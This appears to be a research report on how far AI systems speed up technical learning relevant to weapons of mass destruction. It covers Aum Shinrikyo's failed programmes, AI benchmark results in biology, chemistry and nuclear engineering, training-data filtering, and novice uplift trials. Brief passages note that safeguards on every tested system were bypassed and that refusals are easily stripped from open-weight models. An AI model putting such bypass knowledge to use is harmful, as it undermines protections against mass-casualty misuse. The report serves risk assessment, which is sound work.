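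Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult that first predicted the end of the world and then tried to bring it about, is the best-documented case of a private group with money. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the cult had about 4,000 members in 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995. It controlled some two dozen properties, ran offices in the United States, Germany and Russia, and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. It bought land in Australia, intending to prospect for uranium for nuclear weapons. Prospecting would have been the first step on the longest route to a nuclear weapon, and the cult never made one.

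*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) is the source of most of what we know about the cult's other weapons programmes. It draws on interviews with former leaders, some of them in prison. (Bleek worked on the early stages of the research.) The biological programme began in 1990 and failed. The cult tried several times to spread biological agents, but apparently nobody fell ill, not even members who exposed themselves by accident. The chemical programme did better. The cult released sarin, a nerve agent, in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The two attacks killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), the Center for a New American Security's account of the study's launch.

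The chemical work still took several years. The cult was already building chemical weapons facilities in autumn 1990, about four years before the attack in Matsumoto. When police then arrested three of its leaders for land fraud, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological plants. It did not restart the biological work until 1992. Danzig and colleagues describe the police pursuit as remarkably lax but found that it still seriously disrupted the work.

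The cult had graduates, but in the wrong specialities. The head of the biological programme had studied agricultural and veterinary medicine and then virology, and he had little practical experience with bacteria, which the programme depended on. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", Danzig said at the launch, but he thought a properly trained chemist could largely follow a recipe. Bleek thinks the biological programme most likely failed because the cult never obtained a dangerous organism. If so, even a better bacteriologist would have had to notice the problem before they could succeed, though they probably would have noticed it.

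Aum Shinrikyo's organisation made things worse. *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011) reprints the study's main observations, including that the leaders did most of the work themselves to keep it secret, which limited the skills available to them. The strict hierarchy let them launch programmes quickly but gave power and money to people with poor judgment about the science. CNAS adds that the leaders often exaggerated their progress to please Shoko Asahara, the head of the cult. The managers of Iraq's centrifuge programme made the same mistake, although they had a state's budget.

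It is hard to know how far to generalise from one very strange group. Bleek blames the cult's failures as much on bungling as on the inherent difficulty of the weapons, and warns that others may be less inept. Danzig and colleagues were struck by the cult's persistence and suggest treating a group's early failures more as a warning than as reassurance. We therefore can't infer from this case how long a well-run group would need, but thousands of members, millions of dollars and several people with scientific training did not give this private group the capabilities that even a mediocre state programme has.

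### Could a private group succeed if it had the material?

Experts have argued about this question for half a century. In 1977 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in *The Non-State Adversary*, a chapter of its report on the spread of nuclear weapons, that some clever and competent groups could possibly design and build a crude nuclear explosive with a significant yield. Wier and Bunn (2006) came to a similar view in *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction*. They thought a nuclear attack might be one of the hardest missions a terrorist group could attempt, but saw "few grounds for confidence" that a highly capable group with enough material would be unable to use it.

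These assessments conclude only that nobody can safely count on such a group failing, not that it would probably succeed. Governments deciding how well to guard their stocks need to know this, because one success would be catastrophic. It is much less useful for estimating how long the work would take, and neither assessment gives a duration. In evidence to Canadian MPs, published by openparliament.ca, Bunn said only that a well-organised group would have to keep a focused project going "over a substantial period of time". He also distinguished a crude, unsafe device from the kind of weapon a state would want in its arsenal, so the task he had in mind is easier than the one on Hymans's list.

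Others consider the danger overstated. A 2006 review essay, also called *Nuclear Terrorism*, examined two books that warned of terrorists building their own weapon and judged that threat "greatly exaggerated". The essay added that the threat was not insignificant and left no room for complacency, so the two sides disagree less than the phrase suggests.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a group would try to build a nuclear bomb and whether it could get the material, rather than what it could do afterwards. The Office of Technology Assessment reported "substantial disagreement among experts" about how likely terrorists were to seek a nuclear capability. It pointed out that no terrorist incident in the previous fifty years had killed more than 150 people, even though some groups could have killed many more with ordinary explosives. Mass murder might have cost them supporters and provoked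 a crackdown. It also listed 288 threats and acts of violence against American nuclear sites and offices between 1969 and 1975, including 240 bomb threats, but found no evidence that any group had tried to acquire material for a nuclear bomb.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 ended the pattern of limited casualties, which weakened part of this argument. The part about material has held up better. In 2024, the National Academies did not foresee an imminent attack with a nuclear weapon, although they thought the number of groups that might want one was probably growing. They also worried that technical information available online could encourage such groups to look for material.

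AI systems can make technical information easier to find and understand, but specialists generally regard access to nuclear material as the main bottleneck. Lackner and Kara (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* that this is because a private group might be able to build a crude device with information that is already public. Their report, which draws on meetings between AI developers and nuclear security experts, therefore concentrates on whether AI could help somebody get past the security around nuclear sites, and leaves out weapon design. Some of the experts doubted how much the newest models would help even with that.

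### How much of the gap is knowledge

Bunn told the Canadian MPs that more than 90 per cent of the work and money in the Manhattan Project went into making the nuclear material, and the rest into designing and building the bomb. He thinks producing such material is beyond any plausible terrorist group. The 90 per cent figure measures effort, not time, because the Americans did both jobs at once. But it helps explain why an engineer who starts with refined material is in such a different position, since someone else has already done most of the work.

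That 90 per cent includes knowledge as well as material, because people had to learn how to run the plants. How much this learning matters depends on who is doing it. Union Carbide's forecasts and Kemp's study both suggest that industrial states can learn this without outside help, although it may take them years. A private group that learned everything the engineers knew would still need a plant, a supply of uranium and years without interference.

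Someone who already has the material still needs two kinds of knowledge. The first is an understanding of how a weapon works. The Nth Country physicists used the open literature to produce a design in about three person-years, including the time they spent writing it up. The second is practical skill, which includes making the parts, noticing when something has gone wrong, and judging whether the finished device would work. The Nth Country Experiment left most of this out. Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme failed at least partly because it lacked this kind of skill.

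Organisation also depends partly on knowledge, since somebody has to know how to run a technical project. People mostly learn this by working in organisations that already do it well, which is one reason Khan's years at Urenco helped him more than his blueprints alone would have.

The time gap between a skilled engineer with refined material and a low-resource actor comes mostly from differences in material and organisation. Written knowledge probably contributes least, since both can read the same papers. Practical skill matters more, but lacking it usually slows a programme without stopping it. How much time faster learning could save depends on how many other steps have to wait for that learning.

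## How fast have AI systems gained expert-level technical knowledge?

AI models have improved quickly on tests of technical knowledge. Developers train them on a large share of what people have written, including published technical papers. Since 2024 or 2025, the best models have scored higher than people with doctorates on several difficult tests in biology and chemistry. Nuclear knowledge is harder to judge because the public tests cover mostly textbook material and governments keep most of their own results secret.

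### Three ways a model can come to know something

People say a model knows a subject when it correctly answers questions about it. The information behind a correct answer can come from three places.

AI systems gain most of their technical knowledge in the first and largest stage of training, on a huge collection of text. Developers don't pick the facts one by one. If the collection includes nuclear engineering textbooks, chemistry journals and forum posts by laboratory technicians, the model learns some of what is in each. It usually retains a fact better if many documents repeat it in different words.

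The developer, or anyone else with a copy of the model, can then train it further on text from one field, which researchers call fine-tuning. The model already handles language and general science, so fine-tuning needs far less text and computing power than the original training. The change lasts, and any copy made of the fine-tuned model includes it. Outsiders can do this most easily with an open-weight model, whose numbers the developer has published for anyone to download.

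The third source is whatever the model reads while it works, such as a manual the user pastes in or the results of a search. The model loses this information when the session ends, unless somebody saves it and supplies it again. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives an example from the design of plasmids, small rings of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. Models with search tools could find the DNA sequences they needed in online databases, even without instructions on which sequences to use or where to look. They still struggled to complete a whole design, for example because they joined the pieces in the wrong order.

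A model tested without tools can use only what it learned in training. If it can search, its score also reflects what it found, so the score may be a poor measure of what the model knows without searching.

### Why a model's rate of learning is unlike a person's

Models need far more text than people do. Meta reported that it trained Llama 3, released in April 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is roughly 11 trillion words. Someone who read for eight hours every day at 250 words a minute would read about 44 million words a year, or 2.2 billion in fifty years. Reading Llama 3's training text would take about 5,000 such lifetimes.

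Most of the text a model trains on has nothing to do with physics or chemistry, so comparing its reading with a student's is a little unfair to the model. Still, a physics student becomes competent after a few shelves of books, along with lectures, laboratory hours and conversations with people who know more. The student learns much more per page, but the model takes less time because developers split its reading among thousands of computer chips and finish in weeks or months.

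People learn gradually and usually one subject at a time, whereas AI models gain knowledge mostly in steps, when a developer releases a new generation. Each generation tends to improve in many fields at once. An author at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, notes that scores on many benchmarks appear highly correlated across fields. A company that wants a better programming assistant may therefore produce a model that also knows more chemistry, even without intending to.

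The biggest practical difference between AI systems and human experts is that AI systems can be copied. Once a company has trained a model, it can run thousands of copies the same day and pay only for the computing power. If the model is open-weight, other people can do the same. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on tests of cyber skills as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If other fields are similar, models with the same knowledge as the leading closed models will be available to download within about half a year, without the companies' filters or monitoring.

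Forecasting from these trends is risky because their pace changes. The institute had estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models can complete doubles every eight months. *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that it cut that estimate to 4.7 months within one winter.

A model can't read what nobody has recorded, however much computing power it has. Before somebody wrote down the cause of Iran's centrifuge failures, for example, a model could not have read it, but might have guessed it by reasoning from other things it had read, as a good engineer might. Developers now pay specialists to write questions and worked answers for later training, so some know-how that used to stay in people's heads is becoming text.

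### The record against human experts

The AI Security Institute has published one of the longest series of comparisons between AI models and human experts. It wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one for biology and one for chemistry, covering subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. In 2022, models scored roughly 23% in biology, about 40% below the experts' score. A model first beat the biology experts at the beginning of 2024, and by 2025 the best models scored roughly 61%, about 60% above the experts. Models lagged in chemistry but were catching up quickly.

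The table also includes the institute's troubleshooting tests, in which a model or person must work out what went wrong with an experiment, and a separate virology test.

| Test | Experts' score | When a model beat the experts | Best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions (AI Security Institute) | 38% | Early 2024 | About 60 per cent above the experts in 2025 |
| Written troubleshooting (AI Security Institute) | 44% in biology, 38% in chemistry | Mid-2024 | Almost 90 per cent above the experts in 2025 |
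| Troubleshooting with images (AI Security Institute) | 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks | Mid-2025 | Above the experts |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.1% | By early 2025 | 43.8% |

The institute also tested whether models could write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Models first wrote protocols that were judged feasible, on a ten-point scale, in late 2024. The institute then confirmed in a laboratory that some of them were feasible. A model writes a protocol within seconds, while a human expert needs several hours.

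The models took about three years to go from well below the biologists to well above them, roughly the length of a British doctorate. The comparison is of limited use because a doctoral student is one person working on one problem, while the models' progress took thousands of engineers and enormous amounts of computing power. The same models also got better at law and programming over that period.

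The experts scored low partly because the institute made its questions hard on purpose and spread them over many topics. A biologist who has spent a career on one family of proteins will miss questions about the others, so a model can outscore the biologist without knowing more about that family. The institute also uses AI models to grade answers to its troubleshooting questions, and says that checking their grading is still a large part of its work.

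The Virology Capabilities Test accounts for the breadth of models' knowledge by giving each virologist only questions from their own specialities. The virologists, who could use the internet, averaged 22.1%, and the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8%, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026). METR reports that o3 beat 94% of the virologists in their own specialities. This result is probably the strongest single piece of evidence that a model had reached expert level in a dangerous field by early 2025.

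But o3 was also wrong on more than half of the questions. An experienced virologist would catch many of these mistakes, but a novice might spend weeks following one. A 2025 laboratory trial found that novices with AI did not do significantly better overall than novices with only the internet. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the mid-2025 models had made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The older models were also much worse at handling badly worded questions. Benchmark questions are usually carefully worded, so the 2025 scores probably overstated how useful those models would be to a confused beginner. The scores of 2026 models may overstate it less.

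The best-known test of general expert knowledge is Humanity's Last Exam, which Phan and colleagues introduced in January 2025. It covers many academic disciplines, and the best model in their paper scored 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% in November 2026, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The rise is real, but the two scores aren't fully comparable, because Fable 5.2 could use tools and the models of early 2025 answered without them. The early scores were also low by design, because Phan and colleagues removed questions that the leading models of the time could already answer. A test built this way will show fast early progress even if models improve at a steady rate. And since the exam covers a wide range of subjects, we can't infer from a high score how much a model knows about any particular dangerous one.

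METR says that most benchmarks seem to be beaten within months. When models scored below experts, a company could use the result to help rule out serious risk. Once models score above experts, the same test can't show whether they are dangerous, because nobody knows how far above experts a model has to be before it poses a serious risk.

This is partly why developers now test their models on longer pieces of work. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a document describing the model's tests and risks, that it was treating the model as having capabilities relating to the synthesis of known chemical or biological weapons, but not novel ones. It added that the model's failures limit how far it can substitute for scarce human experts.

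Seven weeks later Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes the main results from its system card. Anthropic gave participants, including teams of experts, two research scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths, and graders judged their reports. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it.

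These estimates and opinions are weaker evidence than a comparison group would be. The increase also doesn't measure seven weeks' progress, because Mythos 5.2 is a more powerful class of model than Opus 5.5. The more informative result may be that no report has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model highly capable at reviewing literature and doing computational analysis, but much worse at judging which technical details mattered and whether an idea was new.

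### What the public tests of nuclear knowledge measure

Public evidence on nuclear knowledge is much thinner. *NuclearQA* (Acharya, Munikoti and colleagues, 2023), from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, is a set of 100 expert-written questions on the physics, chemistry and materials science of the nuclear field, split about equally between easy, medium and hard. Experts graded each answer by hand on a scale from nonsense to correct. Llama 2 did best of the four models, with 27 fully correct answers, but 32 of its answers were nonsense or off topic. The other models got between 5 and 16 right.

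Acharya and colleagues called these models state of the art, but they were small, with at most 7 billion parameters. The team did not test GPT-4, which was already available and much stronger. The result therefore describes the small models of 2023, and anyone who applied it to the whole field would have underestimated the risk.

In June 2026, Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues at Los Alamos published a larger test, *NuclearQAv2*, with 1,239 questions based on a standard nuclear engineering textbook. It has 750 yes-or-no questions, 206 calculations (any answer within 15 per cent of the correct one counts) and 283 questions that need an answer of a few words. The team tested nine models, six of which appear here.

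| Model | Yes or no | Calculation | Short answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B (open-weight) | 79.6% | 79.1% | 78.3% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.9% | 72.3% | 81.0% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.2% | 66.5% | 82.3% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.1% | 67.0% | 74.8% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3 70B (open-weight) | 76.0% | 57.1% | 67.5% | 70.9% |
| Mistral 7B (open-weight) | 38.3% | 3.1% | 51.6% | 35.5% |

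Anyone can download the top-ranked model. Its lead over GPT-5.4 is too small to mean much, but even a tie suggests that people can use a model with this level of textbook knowledge without a company's permission.

Progress looks slow here compared with the biology tests. GPT-5.4 scored only about six percentage points higher than GPT-4o, which dates from May 2024. The test itself may be part of the reason. Four models, including one from NVIDIA that isn't in the table, scored between 79% and 81% on the yes-or-no questions, and it would be odd for models of such different sizes to lack knowledge of the same fifth of a textbook. An older AI model, Llama 3, wrote some of those questions and all of the short-answer ones. Yuchi and colleagues checked the questions by hand but acknowledge that using an older model may have limited their quality. Bad questions or wrong answer keys could account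 for some of the roughly 20% of answers marked wrong.

Other features of the test also make the scores harder to interpret. Guessing gets about half of the yes-or-no questions right, so a score of 80% on them is weaker evidence of knowledge than 80% on the calculations. Mistral 7B scored below half on the yes-or-no questions, probably because it failed to answer in the required format. Yuchi and colleagues also told the models to answer without showing any working, which may have hurt the older models most on the calculations.

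NuclearQAv2 has no human baseline, so nobody can tell from it whether a model is at the level of a student or a professor. It looks much like a university examination on enrichment theory, which is the easiest of the three tasks that people might mean by "learning enrichment". The best models would probably pass such an examination. No public test comes close to the task that the Nth Country physicists had in 1964 or covers the judgment that experienced designers acquire over ten years.

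Other public tests with a nuclear label measure something other than technical knowledge. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tests which policies models choose in 151 scenarios about escalation, arms control and the spread of weapons. Companies often report on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks together, but they don't test the four equally. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) lists automated CBRN tests made up of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology, 408 on chemistry, and the virology test, but no nuclear set. Amazon's work with Nemesys Insights did include nuclear tasks, but in those, human participants wrote plans. The AI Security Institute's trends report has chapters on chemistry and biology, cyber skills and persuasion, but no nuclear results.

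The AI Security Institute withholds the details of its high-risk tests to prevent misuse. The problem is worse for nuclear weapons, because a correct answer key to questions about weapon design would itself contain design information. American law restricts that kind of information no matter who writes it down.

Governments could in principle keep the questions secret and publish the scores. Scale AI did something close to this in October 2026, when it released results from DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve either legitimate research or harm. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes it as the first benchmark from Scale's research agreement with the US government's AI testing centre. Of about 30 models tested, the typical one got 50% right and the best about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.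 Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so a government needs questions that no model has seen.

A model's score on a test of nuclear knowledge would be more awkward to publish than a chemistry score. A high score would show a would-be bomb-maker which model to use, and if agencies published only low scores, people would soon infer that unpublished scores were high. Outsiders therefore have to guess from other fields. Scores tend to rise together across fields, so models' knowledge of published nuclear material has probably grown along with their knowledge of biology. This guess could be badly wrong for the parts of the subject that are mostly secret.

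### Withholding dangerous text from training

Developers mostly control dangerous knowledge by training models to refuse certain requests and by monitoring what users ask. These measures restrict access to the knowledge but leave it in the model. Anthropic, for example, sells one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards and is available only to approved organisations. The AI Security Institute has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested, though some took its experts many hours. Users can cheaply remove the refusals from open-weight models.

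If a model's knowledge comes from its training text, removing dangerous text should keep it from learning dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and filtering out text related to biological threats. The filtered models knew much less about the subject, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

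The researchers then tested whether someone could restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models further on up to 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text, over as many as 10,000 training steps. The models still substantially resisted relearning it. Safeguards that developers add after the main training had rarely survived more than a few dozen steps of such training. Someone reading eight hours a day would need about five years to read 300 million tokens, although a computer gets through that much text quickly.

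Anthropic ran a related experiment in the same year, using an automatic classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons before training. It reported that the amount by which the model beat guessing on a test of harmful knowledge fell by 33 per cent, with no significant harm to useful abilities. Because guessing alone gets some answers right, the number of correct answers fell by much less than a third.

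Evo 2 is a model that learned from DNA sequences instead of words, and its developers filtered the genomes of viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers then trained it further on data from 110 such viruses, which gave it a modest ability at one of the prediction tasks that one might have expected the filtering to block. Chan and colleagues, who describe this work, conclude that filtering alone isn't enough.

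The two sets of findings differ less than they seem to, because "substantial resistance" and "modest ability" could both describe a model that recovers part of what it lost. The studies used different kinds of data, model sizes and tests, so nobody yet knows how much further training it takes to undo a given amount of filtering. It also isn't clear how far the results apply to the largest models. A model trained on much broader data might work out some of the missing material from related subjects, which a model with 6.9 billion parameters couldn't do. The AI Security Institute calls the evidence early and says it remains unclear how targeted and effective filtering can be in practice.

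Filtering a model's training data also doesn't stop it from using information it is given later. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use the relevant information when they supplied it, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore works best against knowledge that is hard to find. If a document is easy to find, a model with a search tool can read it, or a user can paste it in and ask for an explanation.

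Nuclear technology would be hard to filter from training data because peaceful and military enrichment overlap, which is also why inspectors find it hard to tell a peaceful plant from a military one. A filter that removed everything about enrichment would also remove much of what a student of reactor fuel needs, while one that kept the peaceful material would keep most of the basic science. Government secrecy, which predates AI models, already limits how much detail about weapon design reaches training data. Like a filter, it fails if somebody leaks the documents and a user gives them to a model.

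## Does AI help people do technical work they could not do before?

A model that outscores virologists on an exam may still be little help to a beginner in the laboratory. To test whether it helps, researchers have to recruit people, give only some of them AI, and compare what the two groups can do. They have done this mostly in biology.

Romero-Severson and colleagues note that governments can contain nuclear threats by controlling fissile material, but biological threats start from organisms that occur in nature and can be handled with ordinary laboratory equipment. Practical skill is therefore one of the main barriers to biological threats, which makes trials of that skill relevant to assessing them. Biologists can also practise many of the techniques needed for a dangerous organism on harmless ones.

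No public nuclear equivalent of these trials exists. It would need plants and material that states guard closely, and its grading would be secret, as nuclear test questions already are. Amazon's nuclear tasks involved only written plans. Governments may have run fuller tests in secret.

### The Active Site trial

The largest trial of practical work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Active Site, a research non-profit, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Most were undergraduates. Half studied a biological subject, about a third studied another science or engineering subject, and the rest mainly studied the humanities.

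An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using AI. They then had 39 four-hour sessions, 156 hours in all, in a fully equipped laboratory. The staff taught them only safety and gave them goals without instructions, along with a stock list that included items they didn't need. They could try each task as often as they liked, and the scientists who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

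Three of the five tasks made up the core sequence, which models the main steps of building a virus from its genetic code: growing human cells (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and producing a virus, in this case a harmless one. The table combines figures from the paper and from Active Site's summary.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
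| Cell culture (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The bottom row shows the main outcome, which the researchers had chosen in advance. Five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed the core sequence, so AI gave no detectable advantage. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either. The difference in cell culture came closest to significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, that difference was larger and statistically significant, with success rates of 79.7% in the AI group and 62.5% in the internet group.

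Because few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that pooled results from all five tasks and allowed for differences in participants' skill. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of completing a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 in 100 novices would complete a task with the internet, about 14 would complete it with AI, with a plausible range of 7 to 26. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. It is still the best single estimate of practical uplift for mid-2025 models, and it makes a threefold effect unlikely.

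### Six days sooner

Participants with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner than those without it (P = 0.02), and in fewer attempts. The six-day difference is one of the few direct measurements of how much faster people acquire a technical skill with AI, because the novices started on a known date, worked towards a defined task, and passed or failed a laboratory measurement. Most figures for the time AI saves are estimates, such as the 15 working days that Anthropic's graders assigned to reports written with Mythos 5.2. Most uplift trials compare scores and provide little information about time.

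The trial numbers its days by session (7 August is day 28), so the six-day difference is probably six sessions, or 24 hours of work out of a possible 156. It is a difference in average time without success, and people who never succeed count as still trying when the trial ends. The gap therefore reflects both faster and more frequent success in the AI group. If every successful participant in both groups had finished halfway through, the AI group's extra successes alone would have produced a gap of about two and a half days.

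Hong and colleagues treat the figure as only a rough indicator of efficiency across the whole workflow, because participants worked on several tasks in parallel and could choose how to divide their time. They made the same comparison for the other tasks and for the core sequence and found no significant difference. One significant result among several comparisons is weaker evidence than it would be if it were the only comparison. The trial also can't show whether anyone kept the skill, because the last follow-up was on the final day.

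Novices also needed less help than expected with cell culture, which more than half of the internet group learned in eight weeks without a teacher. Hong and colleagues had expected it to be hard because it depends on habits of cleanliness and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which biologists usually learn from a mentor. This tacit knowledge seems easier to pick up from videos and practice than many people assumed.

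### What the low completion rates hide

Four people succeeded in one group and five in the other, so one or two lucky people could have reversed the main result. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence, and 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect that difference. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By the rule they used to choose their sample size, detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 350 people in each group. The lack of a significant difference is therefore consistent with both no effect and a fairly large one.

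Completion rates also count a participant who failed at the last step the same as one who never started. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the AI group completed each step except the final one of molecular cloning. These 21 leads are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps build on one another. Anyone who reaches the fifth step has usually completed the first four, so a group that starts more tasks will tend to lead at every later step. In a separate analysis of how far participants got, the estimated probability that AI helped ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

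This pattern fits people's reports that AI helps them start a task, by telling them what it involves and what to look for, but helps less with finishing it. The eight-week trial was too short to show whether people with more time would turn an early lead into a completed task or get stuck at the same place as everyone else.

The success rates, though low, may also overstate how often people would succeed outside the trial. Active Site supplied the laboratory and all the materials, and it simplified the cloning. Participants didn't have to join the steps into one project. Four or five people in each group could do three separate tasks under these conditions, which is much easier than setting up a laboratory and producing a virus in it.

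### Why AI helped less than people expected

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. The actual results were 6.6% and 5.2%.

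| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, even though they know the work best, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for beginners. But their two medians imply that AI multiplies the chance of success by about 1.3, which is close to the pooled estimate of 1.42, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. The virologists may have misjudged how well novices would do but been roughly right about how much AI helps. With 17 virologists, this could also be chance.

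After learning the results, forecasters gave a median estimate of 7% for the AI group's success rate if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. Their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

One explanation for the disappointing result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which a model can't convey in text. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and videos show hand movements that are hard to describe. People who used AI heavily were no more successful at cell culture than people who used it lightly. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to see AI as less useful, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

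But the models also gave bad advice. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues published an analysis of the participants' conversations. They looked closely at a step in the cloning task that needs no manual skill, choosing which pieces of DNA to join and by what method. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but many of them had asked for several pieces, including the right ones. According to the participants' notebooks, only 29 of the 60 used a combination and method that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (about 41%) succeeded at the hands-on part, compared with 20% of all 60.

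Hands-on skill was thus a smaller obstacle in this task than the headline result suggested. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether the people who chose wrongly would have failed at the bench anyway, and those who chose well may have been more capable. But if all 60 had received perfect advice and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 people, or nearly a third of the AI group, would have completed the task, compared with the 18% of the internet group who did. Uplift for cloning would then be about 1.8, still well below what many people had feared.

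Some participants also made poor use of the models. Four in ten AI users never uploaded a photograph, although the models could have analysed images of their cells or equipment. In a commentary published by METR (2026), one of the trial's co-authors concludes that trials like this measure a model's ability and people's skill in using it together. Their results may therefore understate what a more practised user could achieve.

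### Tasks on a screen

A trial of computer-based work published the same month had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices questions and exercises from eight sets of biology tests relevant to biosecurity. Ten people with backgrounds such as English and philosophy answered mostly multiple-choice questions over two months, switching between working with and without AI. Another 47, with scientific backgrounds and some programming experience, typically did one longer exercise each, either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

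In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to a little over 17% with it. The ratio U defined earlier is therefore about 3.5, compared with 1.42 in the Active Site trial. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. It is the odds of being right with AI (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) divided by the same odds without AI.

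Both trials used models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain the difference. The kind of work probably explains much of it. Chan and colleagues also suggest that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. The participants differed too. Some people in the computer-based study had experience testing AI models, which few real novices have.

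Expert scores were available for four of the eight tests, and novices with AI outscored the experts on three. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts and 5.1% for novices without AI. The comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while Zhang and colleagues describe the novices' time as ample. On a test of molecular biology methods, the experts scored 32.5% and novices with AI scored 25.3%.

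The models working alone often did better than the novices using them. The best model scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test, almost twice the score of the novices with AI. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, but those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher. Beginners who can't tell good answers from bad ones may do best to copy the model's answers, at least on an exam. The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, on which assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But a few participants found questions from that exam posted online in full, and the team stopped collecting data on it early, so the novices' higher score may have nothing to do with combining people and AI.

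AI gave no advantage in one of the eight tests, a long exercise in designing a virology experiment. The organisers had given every participant the published paper that the exercise relied on. The internet group scored 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%, a difference too small to be meaningful. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper meant participants had to read the right source rather than find it. The result is hard to interpret because they also left out part of the instructions by mistake, and some models refused to help. If their explanation is right, much of AI's benefit to novices on written tasks comes from finding and selecting the right information, and the benefit shrinks when someone else has already done that.

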